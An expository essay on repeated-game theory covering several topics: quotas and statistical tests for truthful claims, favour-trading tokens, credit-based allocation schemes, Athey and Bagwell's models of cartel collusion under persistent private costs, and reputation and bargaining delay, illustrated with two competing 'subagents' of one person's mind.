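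Escobar and Toikka test the pattern of claims as well as their frequency. Their rule groups evenings by both parties' claims the evening before and the other party's current claim, then checks each group separately. After claiming 1, an honest music subagent claims 3 about a tenth of the time, whatever the work subagent claimed. A music subagent that copies work's last claim will instead claim 3 every time work's last claim was 2. It fails the test, and from then on the rule replaces its claims with random ones that have the right pattern. The test allows smaller deviations in groups with more evenings.

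A simpler test that checked whether the two parties' claims are correlated would let a dishonest subagent make an honest one fail by copying its past claims. Under Escobar and Toikka's test, an honest party almost always passes, and the claims it faces follow the same pattern as if everyone were honest. It can therefore secure nearly its target payoff, and every equilibrium of the rule gives payoffs close to the target, as under a quota.

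### The theorem for parties with no planner

Two subagents without a planner have to carry out the rule themselves. In Escobar and Toikka's model, each party learns its type every evening and sends a public message. After everyone sees the result of a shared random draw, the parties choose actions in public. Escobar and Toikka prove that sufficiently patient parties can get as close as they like, in equilibrium, to any Pareto-efficient payoffs above a floor called the stationary minmax value.

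Each party has finitely many possible types, and its type follows an independent Markov process that the parties' actions don't affect. Every combination of types can eventually lead to every other. A party's payoff depends on everyone's actions but only on its own type. With three or more parties, the proof also requires that each party can be punished separately. Escobar and Toikka show that this is possible in almost all games.

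A party's stationary minmax value is the lowest average payoff that the others can hold it to by repeating one fixed action. In symbols it is

min over a₋ᵢ of E[max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θᵢ)],

where a₋ᵢ is the others' fixed action, aᵢ is party i's best response, and θᵢ is its type, averaged over the long run. If each subagent owns half of every hour and the hour is worth 10 or 1, the other can do no worse to it than keep its own half. The minmax value is then 2.75, well below the target of 3.875. If work owns the whole hour, its minmax value is 5.5, and the theorem no longer supports sharing.

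The parties use this floor as a threat. If one of them departs from the agreed decision, the others hold its payoff near its minmax value for a while. Cooperation then resumes on terms that reward the others for the losses they took while punishing.

Escobar and Toikka acknowledge that the floor is sometimes too high. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, a punisher who repeats one action always loses. Each player's minmax value is therefore the payoff from always winning, and the theorem does not cover such games. Punishers could also push a party's payoff lower by learning its type from its responses and adjusting the punishment. In one example, a fixed action holds a party to 0.5, but if the party's type repeats with probability 0.6, a punisher who adjusts can hold it to about 0.43.

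Results of this kind, about what patient parties can sustain in a repeated game, are called folk theorems. An earlier one by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) implied that parties whose types are drawn afresh each period can get arbitrarily close to efficiency as δ approaches 1. Escobar and Toikka extended this to types that persist but keep changing. The types must keep changing because the one-shot impossibility result still applies to types that never do.

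Folk theorems show that good equilibria exist, but many bad ones usually exist too. When a planner runs Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota or Escobar and Toikka's test, every equilibrium gives payoffs close to the target. Two subagents that enforce the rule themselves don't have that guarantee, because they could also settle into an equilibrium in which neither ever gives anything up.

### Keeping count of favours

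Subagents can also exchange favours as chances arise, without scheduling claims in advance. Möbius studied this in *Trading Favors* (2001), and Hauser and Hopenhayn extended the analysis in *Trading Favors: Optimal Exchange and Forgiveness* (2008). In these models, two parties each get occasional chances to do a favour that helps the other more than it hurts the one doing it. Only the party with the chance knows about it, so that party can pretend it had none.

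Suppose that on a quarter of evenings one subagent can do the other a favour, on another quarter the roles are reversed, and on the remaining half neither can. By its own measure, each subagent gains three times as much from receiving a favour as it loses by doing one. The two share a few tokens, and whoever receives a favour gives the other a token. A subagent with no tokens gets no favours until it has done one.

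A token is valuable only because it can be exchanged for a later favour, so another token is worth less to a subagent that already holds several and will take longer to spend it. Suppose that doing a favour lowers a subagent's payoff by 1, and that δ = 0.95. With three tokens in circulation, a subagent's first token is worth 1.98 when it is earned, its second 1.39 and its third 1.08. Each is worth more than the payoff lost by doing the favour, so both subagents will use every chance to earn one. If the subagents added a fourth token, it would be worth only 0.92 to a subagent that held the other three, and that subagent would keep quiet about its next chance to help. The number of favours owed therefore needs a limit, like the balance in Athey and Miller's credit account.

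Because of this limit, some worthwhile favours go undone. With three tokens, one subagent or the other holds all of them half of the time. That subagent then has no reason to help, so a quarter of worthwhile favours are lost. With δ = 0.99, eight tokens can circulate and a ninth of favours are lost. With δ = 0.999, the subagents can use 27 tokens and lose about 3.6%. To cut the loss by two-thirds, δ has to move roughly ten times closer to 1.

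Möbius's simple rule set a fixed limit on the difference between favours done and received. Hauser and Hopenhayn found that, in the best arrangement, a party that is already owed a lot earns less credit for its next favour. Debts also shrink over time when no favours change hands, which moves the balance away from the point where one side stops helping. This forgiveness has to be gradual, because a party that expected its debt to vanish overnight would have little reason to repay it. Colluding firms trade favours in a similar way when one gives up market share today for a larger share later.

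### When nobody knows the distribution

The main objection to Jackson and Sonnenschein's method is that a quota, unlike a token scheme, needs a record of how often each subagent has urgent evenings. In the hour example, suppose music has an urgent use for the hour on half of all evenings and work on only 30%, but the rule gives both a quota of one half. Over a long series, work has to make a false strong claim on a fifth of all evenings. Music's average falls from 4.425 to 3.875 per evening, and work's rises by 0.10. If someone set the quotas by asking each subagent how often it has urgent evenings, both would therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

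Jackson and Sonnenschein reply that a small error in the quota causes only a small loss, and that the parties themselves don't need to know anything about each other's distributions. In their voting example, whoever sets the rule doesn't need to know them either, as long as each voter is as likely to favour one side as the other, with the same spread of intensities. Voters rank the questions from most to least important, and when a vote is tied, the side that ranked the question higher wins.

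Recent work on repeated allocation avoids the problem by fixing each party's entitlement instead. According to *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025), earlier schemes that imitate markets without money required extensive knowledge of the parties' value distributions and gave no guarantees if some parties departed from equilibrium. The newer schemes give each party a share of the hours and compare its payoff with its *ideal utility*, the average payoff it would get if it could take its best evenings up to that share. With equal shares and values of 10 or 1, each subagent's ideal is to have the hour on all of its urgent evenings, for an average of 5 per evening. No scheme can give both subagents this, because their urgent evenings sometimes coincide.

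*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris et al., 2025) presents a scheme in which each party can secure 62.5% of its ideal utility whatever the others do. Each subagent starts with half an artificial credit for every evening in the series. Each evening, either one can ask for the hour, and if both ask, a coin toss decides who gets it. The winner gives up 1.33 credits if it was the only one to ask and 1.78 if both did, because taking the hour does more harm when the other wants it too.

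A subagent only has to know which half of its evenings are better and ask for the hour on those. If its credits last, the other subagent has had to spend credits on every hour it took, so it can't have blocked too many requests. If the first subagent's credits run out, it has already won a good number of hours. Lin and colleagues set the credit charges so that the guarantee is 62.5% in both cases. In the hour example, this comes to 3.125 per evening, above the 2.75 from a coin toss but below the 3.875 from a correct quota.

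Earlier schemes guaranteed less. Auctions in artificial credits, in which the highest bidder pays its bid, first guaranteed half of the ideal. *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) raised this to 59% by randomising the bids. No strategy that bids the same way every evening can guarantee more than 60% in such an auction. With many parties, no scheme can guarantee more than about 63%, even if everyone is honest. If each of n parties wants the hour on a random 1/n of evenings, nobody wants it on about 37% of evenings, and several parties often want it on the same evening.

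Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, gets a stronger guarantee from the same kind of auction by letting bids depend on the credits and evenings that remain. The credits the winner bids disappear, and leftover credits are worthless at the end of the series. A subagent that bids high every evening soon runs out of credits, so its budget acts as a quota without anyone having to calculate one.

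Each party can secure an average payoff close to

∫ Q(u) u^(1/α − 1) du,

taken from 0 to 1, where α is its share of the credits and Q(u) is the value that its evenings exceed with probability 1 − u. The formula corresponds to a rule that gives a party the hour with probability u^(1/α − 1) on an evening of rank u. For the work and music subagents with equal budgets, it comes to 3.875 each, the full benefit of the ideal quota. When the parties' distributions or shares differ, no feasible rule could improve everyone's guaranteed payoff by more than 28.3%. The guarantee holds even if all the others collude. When a party loses, their joint budget falls by exactly the highest bid against it, so they can do no better than a single opponent with the same budget.

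Csóka's guarantee is for long series. If values have an upper limit, the total shortfall over T evenings grows no faster than √T, so the loss per evening shrinks at the same rate as under the plain quota. For a class of well-behaved distributions, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of T.

Parties can also use artificial credits to make shared decisions, such as whether to change the whole evening schedule. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method in which, each round, the parties run a mechanism designed for money and deduct its prices from fixed budgets of credits.

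The guarantees from Csóka and from Lin and colleagues both assume that values are drawn independently each evening. If pressure from work deadlines lasts for weeks, a subagent's urgent evenings come in clusters, and it may run out of credits in the middle of one. Escobar and Toikka's test can handle such clusters, but whoever runs it must know how likely each value is to change from one evening to the next.

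## Collusion among firms with persistent private costs

Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, but no court will enforce the agreement. A firm's costs also often depend on supply contracts or production methods that last for years and that its rivals can't observe. *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) works out which agreements such firms can sustain by themselves. It is the fullest study of parties that must enforce their own bargain while their private information persists.

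In the model, several firms sell the same product to customers who buy a fixed total amount each period at any price up to r. At the start of a period, each firm privately learns what it would cost to supply the whole market. Each firm's cost follows a Markov process, independent of the other firms' costs. The firms may then announce their costs, truthfully or not. Next, each firm chooses a price and a limit on how much it will sell, and everyone can see both. Customers buy at the lowest price on offer. Firms that charge the same price can use their limits to divide the market in any proportion, but they can't pay each other.

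The firms' joint profit would be highest if they all charged r and the firm with the lowest cost supplied the whole market. Athey and Bagwell call this outcome the *first best*. For the work and music subagents, joint profit corresponds to joint payoff, and market share to a share of control over the hour. At price r, the whole market is worth r − θ to a firm with cost θ, so a low-cost firm resembles a subagent with an urgent use for the hour.

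A firm can cheat openly by charging slightly less than r and taking all the customers. The others will notice and can start a price war. A firm can also act as if its cost were different, which nobody can detect. A high-cost firm that claims a low cost looks just like a low-cost firm, so any penalty for the claim also falls on firms that make it honestly.

### New costs every period

Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, had already solved the problem for firms whose costs are drawn anew each period. For the cartel to produce efficiently, a high-cost firm must give up its market share today in return for a larger share later. It receives the larger share when the firms' costs are equal, because shifting sales between equally efficient firms does not raise total production costs. If costs are discrete, the firms can reach the first best at some discount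 factor below 1.

Suppose there are two firms, r is 2.2, and each firm's cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The whole market is worth 1.2 to a low-cost firm and 0.2 to a high-cost one. If the firms announce different costs, the one that announced the low cost supplies everyone. If they announce the same cost, a firm that announced a high cost in the previous period while its rival announced a low one has priority and supplies everyone. If neither has priority, they split the market.

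A high-cost firm that claims a low cost raises its expected share by half the market, which is worth 0.1 today. But the claim either gives its rival priority next period or gives up the firm's own, so the firm loses half the market if their costs match then. Both costs will be low with probability 1/4 and both high with probability 1/4, so the expected loss is 0.5 × (1.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.175. The firm therefore has no incentive to lie if the discount factor δ is at least 0.57.

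The firms need more patience to prevent undercutting. When both costs are low, a firm whose rival has priority earns nothing, but it could earn 1.2 immediately by cutting its price. If undercutting triggers the harshest price war that firms could sustain while ignoring their costs, this scheme needs a discount factor of about 0.75.

The scheme also requires a record of what each firm did. In *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004) studied agreements that treat all firms alike at the start of every period. Firms may have to use such agreements if, for example, an auctioneer announces the winning bid but not the winner. Costs are again new every period but can take any value in a range. If prices always rise with costs, firms can earn no more than under ordinary competition, because the low prices or price wars needed to keep them honest cancel out the gains from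 collusion. Under a common condition on the distribution of costs, patient firms do best if everyone charges r regardless of cost. Athey and colleagues cite a European cartel of cartonboard producers that kept market shares stable and reset its common price every six months.

### Costs that never change

When costs never change, a record of past behaviour isn't enough to make collusion efficient. If two firms' costs differ, they differ in every period, so it is always wasteful for the lower-cost firm to give back market share. Athey and Bagwell found that patient firms may then do best by pooling, which means they all charge consumers' reservation price, r, and share the market equally forever, whatever their costs.

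The reason is a trade-off between efficient production and high prices, which they set out in full in an earlier draft, Athey and Bagwell's *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2004). Let M(θ) be the average market share that a firm with cost θ expects over the whole relationship. As in the single bargain, a firm whose cost is lower by a small amount Δ must earn at least ΔM(θ) more, or it would imitate the firm at θ. So if the cartel gives more of the market to high-cost firms, it can let every firm with a lower cost earn more without tempting anyone to lie. Before a firm learns its cost, its expected profit per period is

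U(θ̄) + E[M(θ) × F(θ)/f(θ)],

where θ̄ is the highest possible cost, U(θ̄) is the profit of a firm with that cost, F(θ) is the probability that a firm's cost is at most θ, and f is the density of costs.

The ratio F(θ)/f(θ) is the probability that a firm's cost is below θ, divided by the density at θ. Firms with costs below θ all gain when a firm at θ gets more of the market. A distribution is *log-concave* if this ratio never falls as θ rises, as with uniform and normal distributions. With a log-concave distribution, the second term would be largest if high-cost firms got most of the market. But a low-cost firm can always copy a high-cost one, so truthful reporting requires that the low-cost firm expect at least as large a share. Under this constraint, the cartel does best by giving every firm the same share. Equal shares at price r also maximise U(θ̄), since the highest-cost firm can't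 get more than an equal share or charge more than r.

Suppose there are two firms, r is 1.2, and each firm's cost is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

| Arrangement | Average cost | Average price | Joint profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best, if costs were public | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Pooling | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Cheapest firm always supplies, costs private | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

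In the last arrangement, a firm with the highest possible cost never sells, so it earns nothing and has no reason to help keep prices up. The others must charge low prices to prove that their costs are low, and they earn exactly what they would in a single round of ordinary competition. Pooling loses about a fifth of the first-best profit because costs are higher, but it avoids those low prices. In this example, firms can sustain pooling if δ is at least 6/7.

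Finding out which firm has lower costs can be expensive, even when the information would stay valid forever. The firms could compete for a while and then give the lower-cost firm a larger share, but Athey and Bagwell point out that the larger the reward, the more a firm must lose to prove that its costs are low. If the winner gets an advantage in every later period, a high-cost firm will accept large losses at the start to pass for a low-cost one, and a genuine low-cost firm has to accept losses large enough to deter it.

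Pooling is also best for any distribution if r is far enough above the highest cost. A high-cost firm then earns a good margin on each sale, so the cartel gives up a lot of profit by excluding it.

Athey and Bagwell's *Supplement to "Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks"* (2008) examines how much of this depends on customers buying a fixed amount. If they buy more at lower prices, one term in the formula, the highest-cost firm's profit, is largest at a high price, while the other grows with the quantity sold and so is larger at a low price. A single price is still best if demand doesn't respond much to price. Otherwise, Athey and Bagwell expect firms with similar costs to charge the same price and firms with very different costs to charge different ones.

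The supplement also covers firms whose unit costs fall as they produce more. Athey and Bagwell proved that, under certain conditions on costs, equal shares at price r beat any scheme in which a firm with the highest possible cost never supplies more than an equal share. This holds even though falling unit costs should favour letting one firm supply everyone.

### When proving a low cost pays

Without log-concavity, the firms can sometimes improve on pooling. In one example from the draft, costs range from 0 to 1, r = 1.2, and 93% of firms have costs in the top third of the range, 6% in the bottom third, and under 1% in between. The density jumps at 2/3, so the ratio F/f drops sharply there. The cartel then gains by giving more of the market to the few firms with costs below 2/3.

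In the first period, those firms charge a low price and the rest charge r. From then on, all firms charge r, but a firm that alone charged the low price gets a larger share of the market. With two firms and δ = 6/7, the low price is about 0.63, and a firm that charges it alone supplies the whole market in the first period and 59% of it thereafter.

The other firm can't get much less than 41%, because the cartel has to leave it enough future profit to keep it from undercutting. If it got nothing after the first period, it would undercut at once, since it could still earn a profit in the resulting price war.

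In this case, the scheme raises expected profits by only about 0.3%, because low-cost firms are rare and give up most of their advantage in the first period. Athey and Bagwell didn't establish whether a more complicated scheme would do better. They note that an observer would see a price war followed by stable collusion, with market shares during the collusion depending on how firms behaved in the price war. A 2003 study by Roos described a price war of this kind that Archer Daniels Midland started in the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, in the early 1990s.

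### Taking turns when costs change slowly

When costs can change, firms can trade market share today for market share next period, because low-cost and high-cost firms place different relative values on the two. Athey and Bagwell proved for two cost levels that whenever firms are more patient than they need to be to sustain pooling, they can do better than pooling by using some of their information.

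The proof uses an *odd-even scheme*. In odd periods, the firms announce their costs, and if only one announces a low cost, it gets a larger share. In even periods, the firms announce nothing, and that firm gets a smaller share. All firms charge r in every period.

Suppose again that costs are 1 or 2 and r is 2.2, but that each cost now stays the same with probability 0.9. A high-cost firm values a unit of market share at 0.2 today and expects it to be worth 0.3 next period, because its cost may fall. With δ = 0.764, it breaks even if it gives up one unit today and gets back 0.87 of a unit next period. At this rate, it has no reason to claim a low cost. A low-cost firm values a unit at 1.2 today and expects it to be worth 1.1 next period. If it receives one unit today and gives back 0.87 of a unit next period, its net gain is 0.47.

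In the best version of this scheme, a firm that alone announces a low cost gets 57.8% of the market and then 43.2% in the even period. The gap can't be larger because a firm whose cost is still low in the even period could take the other 56.8% by undercutting, and a 43.2% share is only just enough to deter it.

The average cost falls only from 1.5 under pooling to 1.494, compared with 1.25 in the first best. Production is more efficient in odd periods, but a low-cost firm must give back part of the market in the next period, when its cost is still low nine times out of ten.

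More patient firms do better, especially if they can postpone repayment. With δ = 0.854, the lower-cost firm can supply everyone in every odd period. Market shares in an even period now depend on the last two rounds of announcements. If only one firm announced a low cost in the earlier round and both did in the later one, the firm that announced a low cost both times sells nothing in the next even period. Both firms then have the same expected cost, so this repayment does not raise the expected cost of production. The average cost falls to 1.41.

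Even for very patient firms, this kind of rotation can't bring the average below 1.37. As costs become more persistent, the largest possible saving shrinks to zero, so there is no jump between costs that change very rarely and costs that never change. Athey and Bagwell proved that, with two cost levels and r high enough (above 2.5 if costs of 1 and 2 are equally likely), the profit from the best agreement approaches the pooling profit as costs become permanent.

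### Giving way in ties

The odd-even scheme makes firms return market share on a fixed schedule, even when this is inefficient. Patient firms can instead wait to return it until their costs are equal, as they did when costs were drawn anew each period. Each period, the firms announce their costs and charge r, and the firm with the lower cost serves the whole market. If their costs are equal, the firm that recently announced a low cost gives up market share.

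One of the draft's examples has two firms, costs of 1 and 2, and r = 2.1. A low cost stays low with probability 0.7, and a high cost becomes low with probability 0.5. Whenever the announcements match, firm 1 gets the following shares.

| Announcements last period | Firm 1's share if both costs are low | Firm 1's share if both costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| Only firm 1 announced a low cost | 0% | 50% |
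| Only firm 2 announced a low cost | 100% | 50% |
| Both announced low costs | 86% or 14%, by coin toss | 100% or 0%, by the same toss |
| Both announced high costs | 70% or 30%, by coin toss | 50% |

A high-cost firm has the most to gain from lying when it has priority. Suppose firm 2 alone announced a low cost last period, so firm 1 has priority if both announce low costs now, and firm 1's cost is high again. If firm 1 claims a low cost, it gets the whole market instead of nothing when firm 2's cost is low, and instead of half when firm 2's cost is high. The whole market is worth 0.1 to firm 1, so it gains 0.085 on average from the lie. But the lie also weakens its claim in the next tie, when the market may be worth 1.1 to it. With δ = 0.75, firm 1 loses 0.13 in present value from that weaker claim.

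Athey and Bagwell set δ at 0.69 in this example, which seems too low for the shares they list. At that level, a low-cost firm that gets nothing in a tie could earn 1.1 by undercutting but expects only 1.09 from later cooperation. The same shares work at δ = 0.75. The firms then achieve the first best, and in the long run their joint profit is 32% higher than under pooling.

Athey and Bagwell conclude in the published article that, with two cost levels, firms can reach the first best if and only if they are patient relative to the persistence of their costs. Skrzypacz and Toikka's condition for parties that can pay each other has the same form. Without payments, persistence also makes firms wait longer for a chance to return a favor, because once their costs differ, they rarely become equal. Athey and Bagwell give no simple formula for how patient the firms must be. Escobar and Toikka's later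 theorem covers any finite number of types, but it guarantees only that very patient parties can come close to efficiency.

### How persistence adds a reason to lie

When a firm's costs persist, rivals can learn about its future costs from its behaviour today, which they can't do when costs are new every period. The firm can therefore also lie to influence what rivals will believe later. This is a problem even without a cartel. If firms compete each period as they would in a single round, each has a reason to charge a little more, because its rivals will then think its cost is higher and compete less aggressively.

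The draft works out this case for two firms whose costs never change. If costs are uniform between 0 and 1, a firm with a cost of 0.4 charges 0.7 in a single round of competition. If the firms will compete again with δ = 0.5, it charges 0.8 in the first period. Once both prices are public, the firms can work out each other's costs, and from then on the lower-cost firm sells at a price between the two costs. These later prices are lower, and on average the firms earn no more than in a single round. For some other distributions, patient firms are so tempted to exaggerate their costs that efficient production can't be an equilibrium.

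Within a cartel, a firm may want its rivals to believe that its cost is low, if that would earn it a larger share later. Pooling avoids this problem because nobody reveals anything. The odd-even scheme avoids it by making honesty best whatever the other firm announces, so beliefs about the other firm's cost don't matter. In the scheme that reaches the first best, last period's announcements affect how likely each firm thinks a tie is, and the shares must keep both firms honest given those beliefs.

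Persistence also affects how a firm can lie about its cost. A firm whose cost can never change contradicts itself if it claims a low cost in one period and a high cost in another, so if it lies, it must report the same false cost every period. If costs sometimes change, a firm can claim a low cost whenever that is profitable and later say its cost has risen.

A low-cost firm is also harder to deter from undercutting when it expects its cost to stay low, because it would still make some profit in a price war. In the example with costs of 1 and 2 and r = 2.2, pooling needs a discount factor of at least 0.69 if costs are redrawn every period. The cutoff rises to 0.75 if costs stay the same with probability 0.9, and to 0.86 if they never change.

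### From market shares to control of the evening hour

The firms' methods for trading market share need only a contested good, a record of who received it and some threat against a party that breaks the agreement. The work and music subagents could use the same methods to allocate the hour they both want. Whichever one had recently claimed an urgent need would give way the next time their needs were equally urgent. They would have to remember which of them had made the claim.

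But the subagents have no customers, so they can't start a price war. If each holds half of every hour by habit, the natural threat is to go back to that habit. In the first example with new costs every period, this threat is much weaker than a price war, and the discount factor required under the same priority rule rises from 0.75 to 0.91. In a market, any firm can also easily take all the business by cutting its price, but whether one subagent can seize an hour that the agreement gives to the other depends on how the mind allocates control.

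The lack of a price also makes pooling harder to avoid. Suppose one subagent's value for the hour never changes, and the other can't tell whether it is always 10 or always 1. With either value, the subagent will make whichever claims bring it the most hours, after discounting. A firm with a low cost can prove it by charging a price that a high-cost firm couldn't afford, but the subagent has nothing comparable to give up. It will report its value honestly only if it gets the same share of control whatever it reports, whether or not the distribution of values is log-concave. The subagents could do better only if they could prove urgency by giving something up, such as by leaving an hour unused.

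If the subagents' values do change, they can take turns without a common scale for comparing those values. Suppose each one's value behaves like a firm's profit in the odd-even example. The less urgent subagent benefits if it gets back more than 0.87 hours tomorrow for each hour it gives up tonight, and the more urgent one benefits if it gives back less than 1.43 hours tomorrow for each hour it gains tonight. Each limit depends only on how that subagent values time tonight relative to time tomorrow, so any rate between the two leaves both better off by their own measure.

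## Reputation: when being remembered helps and when it causes delay

Subagents that take turns with the hour have to remember who had it last, and that memory can support cooperation in two ways. If work breaks the agreement, music may stop cooperating because both expected a breach to end the cooperation, even if music learned nothing new about work from the breach. Or music may be unsure what kind of partner work is, and judge it by its past behavior. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, note that economists call both "reputation", but their survey concentrates on the second, where a party's reputation is what others believe about a lasting trait that they can't observe.

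When only the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, a record of good conduct earns no extra trust. If music is certain what kind of partner work is, then after work has kept a hundred promises the two still face the game they started with, and music has no more reason to trust work than it had on the first evening. Kept promises matter when music is unsure, because each one is evidence about what kind of partner work is.

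### A small chance of a reciprocator

Suppose the two subagents know they will share exactly 1,000 evenings. Each evening, each can do the other a favour that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1.5. If both help, each gains 1. Neither has a reason to help on the last evening, whatever happened before. Helping on the second-to-last evening therefore can't earn a favour in return, so neither helps then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier evening, so they never help each other.

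In experiments, though, people usually cooperate for at least part of a game of known length. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about one player is enough to make this rational. Suppose music thinks there is a 10% chance that work can only play tit-for-tat, helping on the first evening and then copying what music did the evening before. In fact, work is an ordinary subagent that maximises its own payoff.

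If work ever refuses when a tit-for-tat player would have helped, music will know that work is ordinary. Cooperation then unravels as before, so work earns at most 1.5 in total from refusing. Work can expect more if it keeps reciprocating, provided enough evenings remain. With n evenings left, music could help until work first refuses and then stop. This plan gives music at least 0.1n − 0.5 on average, because music has a 10% chance of n good evenings and otherwise loses at most one unreturned favour. Music's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. As long as work copies music's moves, work's total can't fall more than 2 behind music's, so work also expects a large payoff when n is large.

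Kreps and colleagues used this argument to show that, in every equilibrium, the number of evenings on which anyone refuses to help has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With these payoffs, work is certain to reciprocate while more than 52 evenings remain. In any equilibrium that the two couldn't both improve on, they help each other for at least the first 947 evenings. If the chance of a tit-for-tat player is only 1%, that figure falls to 497. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are loose. Even if music were certain that work played tit-for-tat, the formula would allow refusals on the last eight evenings, although music would then refuse only on the last one.

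Work will go on acting like a reciprocator even if music knows that work is ordinary, as long as work isn't sure that music knows. Work hopes to deceive music, and music will act deceived because it gains from the favours.

The kind of doubt matters, however. In another version, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. In some equilibria the players then cooperate until close to the end, but in others they never cooperate, because even two players who enjoy mutual cooperation will cooperate only if each expects the other to. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the original model in the laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

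### A patient party facing newcomers

Reputation is most powerful when a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each meet it once. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) assumed that opponents see all the player's past actions, and that there is some chance, however small, that the player will always take the action it would most like to commit to. They proved that a patient enough player gets at least close to its *Stackelberg payoff*, the payoff it would get if everyone believed in that commitment, in every equilibrium.

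In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm has a new customer every day. The customer orders a customised or a standard product while the firm chooses high or low effort. With high effort, the firm earns 2 on a customised order and 0 on a standard one. With low effort, it earns 3 and 1. The customer wants the customised product only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low. If the game lasted only one day, the firm would choose low effort, the customer would order the standard product, and the firm would earn 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, it would earn 2.

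Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm always makes a high effort. Customers order the standard product only if they think high effort is no more likely than low effort. If the firm makes a high effort after such an order, later customers at least double the probability that it always does so. After six of these orders, that probability is at least 64%, so every later customer orders the customised product. An ordinary firm that always makes a high effort will therefore see at most six standard orders. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, it earns at least 1.88 a day on average. If customers were certain it was an ordinary firm, it could earn only 1 a day forever.

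This calculation assumes that customers see the firm's effort. If they see only how the product turned out, the reputation can't last. Suppose a product turns out well 90% of the time with high effort and 70% of the time with low effort. Customers who are 99% sure that the firm is committed will still be about 97% sure after one bad product, because bad luck is the more likely explanation. An ordinary firm can therefore cut its effort now and then without much harm to its reputation. But over thousands of products, customers will notice that the share of good ones is too low for a committed firm.

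Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, customers eventually learn in every equilibrium that the firm is ordinary, and play settles into an equilibrium of the game with no doubt about the firm's type. If the ordinary firm keeps behaving differently from the committed type, customers can eventually identify it from its record. In equilibrium it can't behave exactly like the committed type forever, because customers would then have no reason to react to a bad product, and the firm would have no reason to make an effort.

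This doesn't contradict the payoff bound. As Mailath and Samuelson (2015) explain in the published version of their survey, the bound applies to the firm's payoff as seen from the start and doesn't cover the distant future. A patient firm can have a long and profitable reputation before it fades. Reputations can also last if customers always have some doubt about the firm's hidden trait, either because the trait changes from time to time, for example when the firm may have new owners, or because customers see only part of the record.

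### When both sides last

The bound depends on customers caring only about today's order. A customer who comes back every day also cares how the firm will treat her later. She may refuse the customised product even when she is sure of high effort today, if she expects accepting it to leave her worse off later. She may also want a reputation of her own, for instance as someone who never pays full price.

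Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, describe a 1993 result by Schmidt that recovers part of the bound for two long-lived parties whose interests conflict. The result favours a very patient party if the other's patience is fixed and the other is very probably ordinary. When the two are equally patient, neither has this advantage. Calabuig and Olcina (2000) studied a firm and a union that bargain repeatedly over wages. If the firm shows that it is willing to compromise, only the union can still pass for stubborn, and a patient enough union will get a high average wage in the long run. Each side therefore has a reason to be tough from the start.

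Abreu and Gul analyzed what happens when both sides try to build a reputation for refusing to compromise over a single division. Suppose the person has just gained a free Saturday every week, and the two subagents can't use any Saturday until they agree on a permanent split. Each subagent has a small chance of being *stubborn*, meaning it demands 60% of the Saturday time and never accepts less. Both discount the future at the same rate r per week. If both were known to be ordinary and could make offers frequently, standard theory would predict an almost equal split without delay.

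When either subagent might be stubborn, an ordinary one starts by demanding 60%, as a stubborn one would. Neither can then make a small concession. If music offered to take 55%, it would show that it was ordinary while work might still be stubborn. Work would then have no reason to accept less than 60%, and Abreu and Gul proved that when offers are frequent, music would give in to that demand almost at once. In effect, each subagent can only wait or give in, no matter who makes offers or in what order.

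If music gives in now, it gets 0.4. If it waits a short time dt, the delay costs it r × 0.4 × dt. But suppose work gives in at a rate λ, so that it does so in that short time with probability λdt. Music then gets 0.6 instead of 0.4. In equilibrium the two must balance, because if music were sure to give in, work would wait for it, and if music were sure to wait, an ordinary work subagent would give in at once. So

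λ × 0.2 = r × 0.4, or λ = 2r.

In general, if the two demand shares α₁ and α₂ that add up to more than 1, party 1 gives in at the rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1),

which is just fast enough to keep party 2 willing to wait.

With r at 2% a week, each subagent gives in at a rate of 4% a week, so agreement takes about 12.5 weeks on average. Only ordinary subagents ever give in, so the longer the standoff lasts, the more likely each is to be stubborn. If each started with a 1% chance of being stubborn, an ordinary subagent will certainly have given in by week 115. In the one case in 10,000 where both are stubborn, they never agree.

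Each ordinary subagent is indifferent between waiting and giving in at the start, so it expects 40% of the value of the Saturdays. Together they expect 80%, and they lose the other 20% to delay. (Stubborn subagents do slightly worse, so the true loss is a little over 20%.) If the subagents were more patient, with r at 1% a week, the average wait would double and the loss would still be 20%. Larger demands increase the loss, because each side then has more to gain from outlasting the other. If each demanded 75%, half of the value would be lost.

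The rate λ doesn't depend on how common stubborn types are, so in this symmetric case the loss remains 20% even if only one subagent in a million is stubborn. Any difference between the two subagents changes the result. Suppose music has a 1% chance of being stubborn and work only 0.1%. If both gave in at the same rate from the start, work would become certain that music was stubborn while work itself might still be ordinary. An ordinary work subagent would give in at that moment, so music would stop giving in shortly beforehand and wait for it. To prevent this, work has to give in immediately with 90% probability. If it doesn't, its reputation jumps to match music's and the two wait as before. Music now expects 0.58, work still expects 0.4, and the loss falls to 2%.

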